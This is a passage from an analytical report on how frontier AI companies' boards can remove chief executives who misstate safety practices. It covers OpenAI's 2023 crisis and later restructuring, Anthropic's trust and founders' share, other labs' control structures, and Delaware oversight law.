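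Better evidence might have helped indirectly. If it had led a third of the employees to refuse to sign, the collapse would have looked less certain, and Murati and Sutskever might have held firm. But the lack of a committed successor was probably the more serious failure. The directors praised Murati as "exceptionally qualified" on Friday and by Sunday were looking for her replacement. They had evidently not made sure that she agreed with the decision or would defend it. After his return, Altman praised his leadership team as "clearly ready to run the company without me". If he was right, OpenAI had people who could have run it, and the directors had failed to win them over.

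### Secrecy before the vote and silence after it

The directors acted suddenly because they expected Altman to fight. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* describes the abruptness as an attempt to keep him from opposing the move, and Toner thought he was already lying to other directors in order to remove her. He did fight, and within two days he had lawyers, advisers and investors working for his return. If Altman had heard of the plan and won over one of the four directors behind it, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. Sutskever changed his mind after a weekend, which suggests that this was a real danger.

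That was a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but it stopped applying once Altman knew. The directors may have had other reasons to stay silent afterwards. Quoting Murati's messages could have identified her as a source, other executives may have spoken to them in confidence, and publicly accusing Altman of lying could have led to a lawsuit. But the directors could have dealt with these problems in advance. They had discussed Altman for weeks without a leak, so drafting a short statement with a few dated examples would have added little risk. They could also have called Nadella an hour before the announcement, when it would have been too late for anyone to organise against the vote.

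Secrecy also made it harder for the directors to check the accusations against Altman. Jason Kwon could have told them what the lawyers had decided about GPT-4 Turbo, but he worked for Altman and might have warned him. To keep the dismissal a surprise, the directors removed Altman without hearing his account or Kwon's.

The directors were also unprepared for the pressure that followed. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner complained that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. This is only her account, and a lawyer who warns directors that they may be harming the company could simply be doing the job. The directors had their own advisers, but the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the board had thought it would ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise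 the company.

### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the investigation Altman had agreed to. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December 2023 hired WilmerHale, where Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. The firm finished in March 2024 after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others.

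Neither Taylor nor Summers had sat on the board that dismissed Altman, which was an advantage, but both had joined under the deal that brought him back. He had also publicly thanked them for having "put their lives on hold" to help during the crisis. The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him. D'Angelo was the only other board member until three new directors joined on the day OpenAI announced the result. This doesn't show that the review was biased, and D'Angelo had voted for the dismissal. But Altman had been back at work for more than three months, and a harsh finding would have forced Taylor and Summers to reopen the crisis they had joined the board to end.

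According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale faulted the old board for dismissing Altman on an "abridged timeframe", without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. But it found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to the news site OODA Loop (2024). The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. They also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

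The press soon overstated this last finding. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) suggests in its headline that the review cleared Altman entirely, but its first sentence says only that the review cleared him of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. Suppose a shop's till comes up short three times on the same cashier's shifts. The owner may be entitled to dismiss the cashier without being obliged to, and neither fact shows whether the cashier took the money. The table separates these questions for Altman.

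| Question | Answer in the published summary |
|---|---|
| Did the directors have to dismiss Altman? | No; his conduct "did not mandate removal" |
| Were they allowed to dismiss him? | Yes; the decision was within their "broad discretion" |
| Was dismissing him a wise decision? | No direct answer, though the lawyers criticised the process |
| Did the directors give their real reasons in public? | Yes |
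| Were Altman's statements to them true? | No answer |

The word "mandate" is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish the standard the lawyers applied. They may have meant that no law or contract required the directors to dismiss Altman, or that good practice did not require it. If they meant the former, Altman could have misled the directors several times and still received this finding, because few kinds of misconduct legally oblige a board to dismiss an executive.

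Both critics and defenders of the old board can find support in the summary, but it does not report what Altman said to the directors. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that it never explains what caused the loss of trust. The lawyers may well have investigated that question, since they examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board. If they did, OpenAI did not publish their findings.

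It is unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers "submitted their report", whereas OpenAI's summary describes only briefings to the committee and "findings". In 2026 The New Yorker reported that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved in the matter disputed this. A written report would let directors look up a particular conversation and compare it with the original messages, whereas in an oral briefing they depend on what the speaker chooses to include. If Altman's account of the briefings is wrong, some of the directors who now supervise him may never have learned the details of the case against him.

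### The changes of March 2024

OpenAI announced reforms alongside the result, so the new board in effect changed policy instead of dismissing the chief executive. The board elected three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It also created committees, including one on OpenAI's mission and strategy.

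Some of these measures match the old directors' complaints fairly well. A stricter conflict-of-interest policy, if Altman complies with it, addresses the allegation that he had not disclosed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. Murati had raised her concerns through a sympathetic director, and a hotline could let employees raise theirs without one. The hotline is less useful to a senior executive reporting a one-on-one conversation with the chief executive, because the details would identify the caller.

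The larger board also had some protection against a repeat of November. The blogger thezvi observed that the new members had the standing their predecessors lacked and no known close ties to Altman. He also noted that neither Microsoft nor the other investors had gained a seat. The new directors might more easily get Nadella or the employees to listen. But they would face many of the same practical problems if they dismissed Altman, since governance guidelines don't prevent employees from leaving or a partner from hiring them.

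None of the March reforms required anyone to show the directors the records of safety reviews, so a director would still have had to think to ask for them. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees releases, only later. The reforms dealt better with undisclosed interests than with false reports about safety, which is understandable if the new directors accepted that safety had not been the reason for the dismissal.

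In the same announcement, OpenAI said Altman would rejoin the board. Losing his seat was the clearest penalty he had accepted in November, and it lasted less than four months.

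## Who has the power to remove the leader at each frontier AI company?

At every frontier AI company, someone has the formal power to dismiss the leader, but that power is weak if the leader can then replace the people who used it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect the directors. Elon Musk very probably has similar control of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google's two founders can outvote all the other shareholders of Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, but nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

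Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders the power to remove its leader. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects and removes most of the company's directors, though the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

It also matters who can change the voting rules, because a leader who expects to lose may try to change them.

### OpenAI: two boards with mostly the same members

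The nonprofit that dismissed Altman in 2023 still controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Altman, who runs the company, and the Foundation appoints and can remove the board's members.

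The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI's shares, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment soon after the restructuring, but neither it nor Microsoft can appoint the directors who supervise Altman.

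OpenAI could not easily restructure without the consent of the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because both police charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and the priority of safety, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published similar conditions.

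Several of these undertakings affect what the directors could do about a leader who misstated safety practices. The Foundation must keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

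In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh the interests it must consider. A director could ordinarily argue that the board should overlook a false statement by Altman because he is worth so much to shareholders. If the statement concerned a safety review, the rule in OpenAI's undertakings that directors consider only the mission would make that argument improper, although they could still argue that losing him would harm the mission.

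The arrangement is weak because the two boards share most of their members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who was not on the company's board within a year of signing the memorandum, and Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The website acknowledges that this met the minimum requirement but suggests that OpenAI may have timed the appointment to answer criticism of its safety record.

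If the company's board hears that Altman gave it a false account of a safety review and decides to do nothing, the Foundation is supposed to replace the directors. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing them takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four votes from the nine people whose conduct was in question.

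The overlap has some advantages. Separate Foundation directors would learn about the company second-hand, and two boards that distrusted each other might spend months arguing over who was in charge during an emergency. The overlap also makes it simpler to dismiss the leader if the directors agree, because nobody above them is likely to reverse the decision. But it adds very little protection if the directors are unwilling to act.

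OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a better check on releases than on the chief executive. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. If the committee discovered that Altman had misreported a test, it could stop the model that day but could not dismiss him. Altman sat on the committee from its creation in May 2024 until that September. Every member apart from Kolter and Christiano must come from the nine directors who serve on both boards.

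Christiano at least has the expertise to recognise a misleading safety claim. Before leaving OpenAI in 2021, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He said this on the day of his appointment, so he probably won't be easy to reassure, but he has only one of the board's eleven votes.

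OpenAI also added two bankers to its board in July 2026, as it prepared to go public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* names them as David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs Bank of New York Mellon and chairs OpenAI's audit committee. Both run heavily regulated companies, so they should know what a trustworthy management report looks like, and neither depends on Altman for his career.

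Money makes it harder for any of the OpenAI Foundation's directors to support removing the chief executive. Observer valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion in March 2026, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion that year on causes including health, jobs and protection against AI's dangers. If a dismissal wrecked the sale of shares, the charity would lose much of its wealth, so its directors could sincerely believe that keeping a dishonest chief executive was the charitable thing to do. The employees who forced Altman's return in 2023 could also threaten to leave again.

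The rules may not be permanent. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should the company's structure stop it from selling shares at a reasonable valuation. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he added. But either attorney general could refuse. Having to ask them is a safeguard because they are the only people in OpenAI's chain of control who don't work with Altman or hold an interest in the company.

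### Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Ordinary investors who bought shares when Anthropic went public in 2026 gained very little influence over who runs the company. Anthropic published its registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October. It filed an amended version on 2 November, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in what The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes as the largest such sale on record. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors.

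Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public for how they do it. Anthropic decided before it went public that this was not enough, so in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of stock.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The Tech Portal reports that they hold four of the seven seats. The trust's power has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the original plan, in which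 the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three.

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust's only power is over who sits on the board. The directors can dismiss him, but the trust is an unusual kind of shareholder, so it can choose directors but can't give them orders.

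Suppose the trustees learn that Amodei told the board a model had passed a containment test that it had failed. If all four Class T directors vote to remove him, they can outvote the other three immediately. If one of the four disagrees, the motion fails by four votes to three unless one of the other three directors supports it. The trustees could then remove the dissenter and elect someone else. This might take weeks if they had no candidate ready, and the new director would still have to judge the evidence independently.

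The indirect route is slower, but it protects against a rash decision. Five trustees who don't manage the company could do great damage by dismissing its chief executive on a rumour, and they would need to find a successor immediately. Directors are better placed to question witnesses and plan succession. The OpenAI directors of 2023 could act alone, and might have benefited from having to persuade someone else first.

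A larger difficulty is that the trustees must first learn of the false statement. The Harvard article explains that the 2023 design entitled them to advance notice of certain key board actions that might materially affect the business. A chief executive's false report about a safety test isn't a board action, so this right alone would not alert them. They would probably depend on a director or an employee to tell them.

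Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. The trust appoints its own members, and Anthropic announced that the newest is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The trust would be a much weaker check on Amodei if he picked the trustees. But self-appointment also means that nobody outside the trust has an obvious way to replace trustees who are too trusting or too busy.

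The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic describes the trustees' expertise as covering AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In a case of suspected misrepresentation, governance experience may be what they need most. Bernanke doesn't have to understand how a model escaped from a test environment to ask when Amodei found out and whom he told. But trustees with little technical knowledge would find it harder to tell whether a missing test was material.

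The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors may have one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 9,410 shares each for Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, and Christopher Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $780,000. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, held 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million. These sums are small compared with Amodei's roughly $20 billion, and all three men had successful careers before they joined. A charitable fund that Hastings set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, though he could not personally profit from them.

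### The founders' share and the route around the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. It has no economic value. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of ordinary shares cannot change the outcome of a vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

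Financial Express reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through personal shareholdings. This raises the founders' total from 50.1% to about 61%. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but even together they could not outvote the founders.

Ordinarily, the trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three. The founders' share gives Amodei no formal vote over the four directors who could dismiss him, but it lets his colleagues fill the other three seats, so ordinary shareholders can't help the trust by electing a critic to one of them. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing a CNBC report, says Anthropic itself warned that the structure could hinder shareholders' attempts to remove directors.

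The founders might also disagree among themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds power. If four of Amodei's co-founders thought he had lied about safety, they could use the share against his wishes. This would probably take strong evidence, because the founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. At Meta, nobody could outvote Mark Zuckerberg. If Anthropic's founders deadlock, the share is voted in proportion to everyone else's, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). They can't tie if all seven vote, but they could if one left.

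Founder LLC was a late addition. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft on 1 June 2026. Legal 500 found no founders' share in that draft, but by 28 September Reuters had seen a version that included one. In the filing, Anthropic justifies the share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be right, but any founder who wants to keep control could make the same argument.

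The share has no expiry date. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the only event known to end it: if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the founders' share, along with the Class E shares it issues to other employees, without paying for either. Five of the seven founders would have to leave before the 90-day period could start, which could take decades.

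Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if they act with the employees, apparently through the employees' shares. Class E shares vote only on certain limited matters, but overruling the trust is very likely one of them. The rule for ending the founders' share fits that reading, because the employees' shares disappear at the same time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

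There was a way around the trust from the beginning, though it originally served investors. The 2023 rules let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders amend the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority was to increase over time as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune still described a supermajority of investors as having a "kill switch".

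If the trust ever tried to remove Amodei, Anthropic's employees might decide the outcome, because they would have a vote. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman reinstated. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but voting to keep a popular chief executive would take much less courage than resigning over his removal.

This is not necessarily bad for safety. Employees are the most likely to know whether a test took place, and those who joined Anthropic for its mission might be furious with a leader who lied about the test. But many of them also have a lot of money in its shares. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell. If the leader were dismissed in those six months, employees would have the most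 to lose from a falling share price and would be least able to sell.

The trustees would have to win the employees' support quickly, with evidence they could show to thousands of people. A confidential finding that Amodei had been "less than candid" would probably not persuade them, just as a similar phrase did not persuade employees at OpenAI.

### Committees and the "controlled company" exemptions

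Anthropic has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Narasimhan and Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, identifies Narasimhan as the head of Novartis and Liddell as a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic or belongs to its founding group, so the committee is formally more independent than one with an executive on it. Narasimhan should be familiar with safety testing, since drug companies must test their products before selling them. But neither man is known as an AI researcher, so they will need to ask experts who don't report to Amodei whether management's claims are true.

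Anthropic's nominating and corporate governance committee is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the directors. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is its president, chairs its board, and is the chief executive's sister.

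The trust exists to keep the board independent of management, so it is rather odd that its power allows a senior manager to help choose directors. The harm is limited because the trust decides for itself how to fill its four seats. But if the trustees rely on the committee to suggest candidates or assess the current directors, Daniela Amodei will have some influence over who judges her brother.

Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with elections staggered like those of the United States Senate. This would slow down a hostile buyer who wanted control of a powerful technology, but also shareholders with a good reason to replace the board. Large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections in this century, according to KSL. Anthropic declined to comment on the plan.

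### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the easiest of the five leaders to remove because DeepMind is a division of a much larger company. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Pichai can dismiss him without a vote of the directors. Hassabis has no special shares, but he founded DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and many of his researchers might follow him to another company.

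A false statement that came through Pichai would be harder for Alphabet's directors to deal with. They oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and other businesses, so they probably spend less time on a particular model's tests than OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors do. The board can dismiss Pichai. Two of its members, Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together have slightly more than half of all the votes, so Pichai keeps his job for as long as they want him to. Because neither founder is the chief executive, they can remove him without giving up any of their own power.

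Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair, chief executive and controlling shareholder. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites him as an example of a founder with super-voting rights, and he has had around 60% of the votes in recent years. If Meta's directors dismissed him, he could vote them out and choose a board that would reappoint him. A director who believes that Zuckerberg has misstated a safety practice can realistically only argue with him, resign, or report him to a regulator.

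The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised harm to children at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The settlement suggests that a company can pay heavily for ignoring a warning that its shareholders couldn't force it to act on, though it doesn't prove that the activists' proposals would have prevented the harm.

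Zuckerberg's control is also being challenged in court. Legal 500 reports that in autumn 2026 plaintiffs asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to review a change to Meta's share structure that was meant to preserve it. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, are in the same court because they tried to increase their control seven years after the company went public. Anthropic's founders secured their control before selling any shares to the public, so buyers knew about it when they invested. This makes the arrangement fairer to investors, but it does nothing to protect people who never agreed to it and might be harmed by an unsafe model.

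xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, as TechYes' *Anthropic has officially filed to go public* (2026) mentions in passing. Any manager who runs xAI from day to day therefore answers to Musk, and only SpaceX's board could discipline Musk himself. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits Times describes the sale as having concentrated power with him. Outside shareholders are thus unlikely to be able to elect directors he opposes. Those directors must also supervise a business that launches rockets and satellites, which leaves less time for questions about AI models.

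xAI also shows how little a public benefit status is worth if one person can give it up. The company registered as a public benefit corporation when Musk founded it in 2023 and ended that status the following year. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a change of that kind would at least involve other people.

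### Accountability or entrenchment?

Supporters of mission-based structures argue that these structures make leaders accountable for more than profit. Critics say the structures mainly protect founders from shareholders who might otherwise remove them. Comparing the companies provides some support for both views.

Critics are right that these structures weaken investors, since public shareholders can't elect a majority of the board at either Anthropic or OpenAI, however badly a chief executive behaves. Anthropic's founders' share is harder to defend because the company already had a trust to protect its mission when it added the share. The trust alone was enough to stop investors from taking control of the board, so the extra share mostly strengthened the founders. Their pledge to give 80% of their wealth from the company to charity, reported by The Straits Times, makes greed a less convincing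 explanation but doesn't make them easier to remove.

But weak investors do not necessarily make a leader unaccountable, and investors do not reliably protect safety. Several of OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return in 2023 before anyone had investigated his honesty. It matters more whether someone outside management can replace the directors. Nobody can at Meta, and almost certainly nobody can at xAI. At Anthropic the trust can, unless the founders and employees combine against it. Anthropic's chief executive might therefore have to persuade thousands of colleagues to help him keep his job, which puts him in a weaker position than a chief executive who can block his own removal.

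OpenAI does worse on this test than its structure suggests. The Foundation has full power over the company's board, but most of its members would be judging themselves. OpenAI's best protections are the attorneys general and the committee's power to stop a release, which both work even if the directors are too fond of Altman or too afraid of the consequences to dismiss him. The paper Fortune reported on also favored Anthropic's model, though it did not treat the tension between mission and profit as solved.

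Neither arrangement has yet faced a serious test. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, and the OpenAI Foundation has not used its power against the company's board since the restructuring. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's old nonprofit board, which was independent enough to dismiss its chief executive but too isolated to make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger legal position against investors than those directors had, but they would face much the same pressure from employees. On present evidence, a mission-based structure makes it more likely that somebody will try to remove a dishonest leader, but it has not been shown to make the attempt more likely to succeed.

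The table compares the five companies as of November 2026.

| Company and leader | Formal power to remove | Main practical obstacle | Independence of the safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The company's board; the Foundation can replace that board | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards; employees may leave; a planned share sale is at stake | Moderate: the chair and Christiano are not on the company's board, but any other members are |
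| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | The board; the trust elects and removes four of its seven members | The trustees may not hear of a false statement; founders and employees can together overrule them | Fairly high: two outside directors, though both own shares and neither is an AI specialist |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board | Researchers may follow Hassabis; Page and Brin can protect Pichai | No directors' committee devoted to AI safety is publicly known |
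| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | The board | Zuckerberg can replace the directors with his own votes | No directors' committee devoted to AI safety is publicly known, and he could replace its members |
| xAI: Elon Musk | SpaceX's board | Musk's power over SpaceX makes a successful vote against him very unlikely | No directors' committee devoted to AI safety is publicly known |

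## What does company law require of directors who doubt a leader's safety claims?

Directors who doubt a chief executive's safety claims may dismiss the executive for almost any honest business reason, but the law almost never requires them to. They do have to set up some way of hearing about serious dangers and respond when they hear of one. They are liable for failing to do so only if they acted in bad faith, which is very hard to prove.

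This section describes the law of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.) Lawsuits about directors' conduct go to the state's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

### The power to dismiss

In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive of Market Basket, a chain of ninety grocery stores in New England with sales of almost $8 billion a year. He had run the company very well, and the directors did not dismiss him over its results. But he resisted supervision and had once told the board, "There's only one boss in the company." According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026), he kept budgets and property deals secret from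 the directors.

In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Travis Laster (2026), one of the court's judges, applied the business judgment rule and ruled for the three directors who had dismissed Demoulas. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. Unless the person suing disproves one of these, the court asks only whether the decision was rational. Laster quotes an earlier description of the rule as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". Demoulas had to show that at least two of the three directors had a conflict of interest, took too little care or acted in bad faith. He argued that they were serving his three sisters, who owned about 60% of the shares, but couldn't prove it.

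The Market Basket ruling would help a board that suspects its chief executive of misrepresenting safety practices. The directors suspended Demoulas partly because of rumours that his lieutenants were planning an employee walkout, and one of their sources was one of his nephews. Demoulas objected that this was hearsay and that they should have investigated first. Laster answered that the rules of evidence do not apply in business, and that how much to investigate before acting is itself a business judgment. By that standard, the OpenAI directors of 2023 probably broke no rule by relying on Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's second-hand memo, though checking them would have strengthened the directors' case. According to a summary of the ruling on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, directors can act on a credible risk before any harm occurs. A skipped safety review usually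 poses such a risk.

Directors can also keep their plans from the chief executive, as ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* explains. But if he sits on the board, they can't deceive him about its meetings. In a 1972 case that Laster discusses, a chairman told a director that a meeting would be postponed, then held it without him, and the court invalidated the decisions made there. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* says that directors can stay silent about the agenda of a regular meeting, but a court may undo the result if they make a false statement or tell a misleading half-truth. A board with good grounds to remove a dishonest leader could therefore have the removal undone because it lied to him about why it was meeting.

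Before suspending Demoulas, the three directors formed a committee that left out a colleague they expected to warn him. Laster accepted the exclusion because the directors had a rational reason for it. He added that a director might have a good claim if colleagues shut him out for a long time while a committee did the whole board's work.

In 2014, Market Basket went through a crisis similar to OpenAI's five days. An earlier board dismissed Demoulas, citing his failure to give it information. Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores, and he returned after he and his sisters agreed to buy out their cousins for $1.6 billion. In 2025, the directors expected him to try again. They hired advisers, suspended him and his closest lieutenants, hired a law firm to investigate, and attempted mediation. In September they dismissed him without cause, so they did not have to prove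 misconduct. The finance chief took over, and Laster found that the company was performing well.

Delaware boards have such broad power that they are free, but not obliged, to dismiss nearly any chief executive, honest or not. Outsiders can therefore learn little from WilmerHale's finding that OpenAI's directors were in that position with Altman.

The business judgment rule also protects directors who look into an allegation and honestly decide to keep the leader, but not directors who never consider it, because they have made no decision for a court to respect.

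### The duty to be informed

The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to respond to the warnings they receive. It comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. He also warned that shareholders who sue directors over an employee's failures must win on "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law."

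The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A bank had paid $50 million in fines because its employees violated the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law. Shareholders sued the directors and lost, because the directors had approved compliance policies, put staff in charge of them and received regular reports. Evidently, a company can break the law on a large scale without its directors breaching their duty.

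Directors can breach their duty of oversight by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. In both cases the person suing must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Many company charters protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a claim for damages must usually rest on bad faith. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery dismisses $700 million derivative suit* describes a case against directors with this protection that failed because the shareholder accused them as a group and did not allege bad faith by each one.

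### What Blue Bell's directors never heard

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made almost only ice cream. In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, led it to recall all its products, shut its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Three people died. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors on the company's behalf. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Leo Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, set out the facts as Marchand alleged them, because the court had to draw fair inferences in his favour at that stage.

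Management had received warnings for years. In 2009 federal inspectors told the chief executive, Paul Kruse, that condensation was dripping into ice-cream cartons. They returned in 2010 and found ten violations, including another drip and a spider near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

None of these tests appear in the minutes of the 2014 board meetings. In September 2014 the vice president of operations told the directors that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified Blue Bell of listeria in its samples, and the directors again heard nothing about listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall on 23 February. The board first discussed listeria two days later and left the response to management. A month later, when officials already suspected a link to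 human infections, the board passed a resolution expressing support for Kruse.

The directors heard about the audit that went well but not about the tests that went badly. If management knew about both, leaving out the tests fits the definition of misrepresentation, even without an outright lie. The chief executive of an AI company could do the same by reporting that a model passed its hacking tests without mentioning that nobody had finished the tests on biological weapons.

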